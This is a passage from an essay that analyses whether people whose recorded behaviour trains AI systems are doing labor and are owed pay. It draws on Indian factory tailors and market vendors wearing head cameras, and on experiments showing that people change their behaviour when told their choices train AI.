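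In some Indian clothing factories, the recording did change the job. AI companies want video from head-mounted cameras to teach robots how hands handle objects. Scroll's *How big tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* describes tailors near Delhi who had to wear these cameras while they sewed. The batteries grew hot against their temples. One worker had to take the camera off before going to the toilet, and couldn't chat with a spouse or wander around while wearing it.

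The tailors' hours stayed the same, so L in minutes is zero, but the discomfort makes c greater than zero. Wearing the camera helps make the record, so it counts as labor. Keeping quiet in front of it is a harm, but it doesn't help train a robot. Egolab, the startup behind the cameras, also offered factories free reports on how long their workers were idle, which gave the tailors another reason to be careful.

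The workers also resisted. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 workers from two factories. Some kept taking the cameras off and putting them back on to make the footage useless, and a manager said nobody wore one for a whole eight-hour shift. The workers received only a carton of mango drink for wearing the cameras.

The staffing company Instawork offered shopkeepers in a Bengaluru market much more money for much less effort. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) reports an offer of 300 rupees an hour, about $3, to wear a camera for five hours a day. Nagraj, who owns a small grocery shop, said he only had to do his regular work. The company has also advertised jobs in rented apartments, where people perform scripted kitchen tasks, say aloud what they are doing, and repeat the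 same task for a whole shift.

| Who | What the recording adds | What they get for it | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's employees | Almost nothing | Nothing beyond their salary | No | No |
| Tailors near Delhi | A hot camera on the head | A carton of mango drink | Yes | No |
| Market shopkeepers | A camera on the head | At first 300 rupees an hour, later 200 or less | Yes | Yes |
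| Kitchen workers | The whole job | 25,000 rupees a month | Yes | Yes |

The tailors and the shopkeepers did nearly the same thing, but only the shopkeepers meet the narrow definition, because only they expected to be paid for it. The tailors' supervisors told them to wear the cameras, so they had at least as much direction as the shopkeepers. A company could therefore avoid the narrow definition by collecting data from people who can't refuse and offering them no pay. This is a serious defect if the definition is meant to identify who is working, but not if it is meant to identify who has a contract.

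Pay doesn't rise with the amount of extra activity either. If a kitchen worker puts in 200 hours a month, she earns 125 rupees an hour for work she does entirely for the camera. The shopkeepers got 200 to 300 rupees an hour for minding their own shops, although some heard that the rate had dropped to 100. Instawork may have had to pay more because the shopkeepers could easily say no, or because footage from a real shop is worth more than footage from a staged kitchen. Statisticians might classify part of the shopkeepers' pay as rent for permission to film them.

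Some people perform for the camera while living their ordinary lives. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) describes a housewife, Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, who earns just over $2 for each hour of video and films herself slicing mangoes. If she films for an hour but would have spent ten minutes slicing mangoes anyway, the other 50 minutes are labor for the robot company.

### Whether anyone can observe a*

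The formula depends on what a person would have done if things had been different, which nobody can observe for any one person. An experiment can still estimate the average difference between two groups.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used a bargaining game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the second accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of participants that their choices would train an AI system. This group rejected unfair offers ($3 or less) more often than participants who were not told this. A second experiment had the same result when participants knew they would never encounter the AI system they had trained.

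The money participants gave up to change a record is a direct measure of c, but the amounts were tiny. Each person played 24 rounds and received 5% of her earnings from one round chosen at random, so turning down $3 cost her about half a cent on average. It is also unclear whether she did it for the researchers. She may have wanted future players to get fairer offers or, as one of the researchers has suggested, she may not have thought about the consequences at all.

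Cen and colleagues measured a similar difference with a music player they built. They told some listeners that the algorithm gave the most weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it gave the most weight to listening time. The first group pressed the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as the second. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs, so the difference came from what listeners believed about the algorithm, not from better song selection. A platform could run a similar test by showing two random groups the same feed, recording the behavior of only one, and telling each group truthfully whether it was being recorded.

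Such a test needs people who have not already been recorded. In later experiments by Treiman and her colleagues, participants kept behaving differently even after they learned that their choices no longer trained anything, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Someone who has used a platform for ten years may likewise have habits that came from knowing that it recorded her. If the platform stopped recording her, her behavior would not show how she would have acted had it never done so.

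An average is enough to estimate how much work a million users do, which would help a data union negotiate, but not to calculate one person's wage. Employers face a similar problem when they pay a team for a joint result, and they usually solve it with a flat rate.

### Feeds that shape what people want

A platform partly controls a*. Suppose that a viewer watches a well-tuned feed for 60 minutes but would have left a duller one after 45. The baseline assumes that the company already has all its information, so the feed is well tuned there too, and a* includes the whole hour. A critic could argue that the last 15 minutes don't serve the viewer's own ends, because the company designed the feed to keep her watching.

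The critic may be right that the company is taking advantage of her. But a snack company that adds salt so that people eat more isn't employing them. If she regrets the 15 minutes, her complaint is that the company manipulated her, and a wage for scrolling would give her a reason to scroll longer.

Feeds can still extract labor when a platform shows people something to learn from their reaction. Suppose two videos in her hour are there only to find out how people like her respond, and she gives up on each after 20 seconds. If the company had already known the answer, it would have shown her something she liked better. Those 40 seconds are extra activity, and she has spent them as a test viewer, a job film studios recruit people for. A platform could count such seconds because its own software chooses the test videos, but outsiders would need access to its logs.

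### Valuable data that nobody worked for

The middle definition leaves out search clicks and traffic reports. Supporters of Data as Labor can object that these are among the most valuable data people supply, but one reason they are valuable is that people don't produce them on purpose. A search company can learn what people want from their clicks because searchers really want an answer.

Data can lose value when people produce it with the collector in mind. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model people who know how a decision maker uses data about them and change their behavior to get a better result. The more heavily the decision depends on the data, the less informative the data becomes, so the decision maker does better by committing to rely on it less. If a search company paid users for every click, many would click on results they didn't care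 about, and the ranking would get worse. So for this kind of data, a company wants a to equal a*, meaning it wants people not to work.

For labels and specialists' answers, by contrast, the company wants the effort. In general, then, pay can improve data that come from delegation or extra activity, but it can spoil data that come from merely observing people.

Leaving the searcher out of the definition implies only that she wasn't working. Her clicks may still be valuable, and there may still be limits on how the company can use them.

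### Contributing, working and being owed pay

A person contributed if a product is better because of her data, or because of data from a group that includes her. Whether she worked depends on what she did. A company owes her pay only if there is a further reason, such as a promise, a law, an ownership right or a principle of fairness.

| Person | Contributed | Worked | Is owed pay |
|---|---|---|---|
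| A driver whose trips improve a traffic map | Yes | No | No, unless she has some other claim |
| The same driver, after the map company promises her $5 a month for her location | Yes | No | Yes |
| A Wikipedia editor whose article trains a chatbot | Yes | Yes | No |
| A data worker whose client throws away her correct labels | No | Yes | Yes |

The data worker's labels improved nothing, but she did what the client asked, and the client still has to pay her even if it wastes the labels. The driver does no work even after the promise, but the company would be cheating her if it kept the $5.

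Someone arguing for paying searchers can easily treat the three claims as one. They may begin with evidence that clicks improve the rankings, then call the searcher a worker, and then demand a wage. The evidence supports only the first step. Someone who wants the company to share its income with searchers would do better to argue directly that people who jointly make a product valuable should get part of the proceeds. That argument has its own difficulties, including how to divide the money, but it doesn't depend on a click being work.

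Supporters of the tailors near Delhi can make a strong case for back pay without that argument, even if the recordings never help a robot learn to sew. The tailors wore the cameras because someone wanted the footage, they would rather not have worn them, and shopkeepers elsewhere in India were earning at least a few dollars a day for much the same thing.
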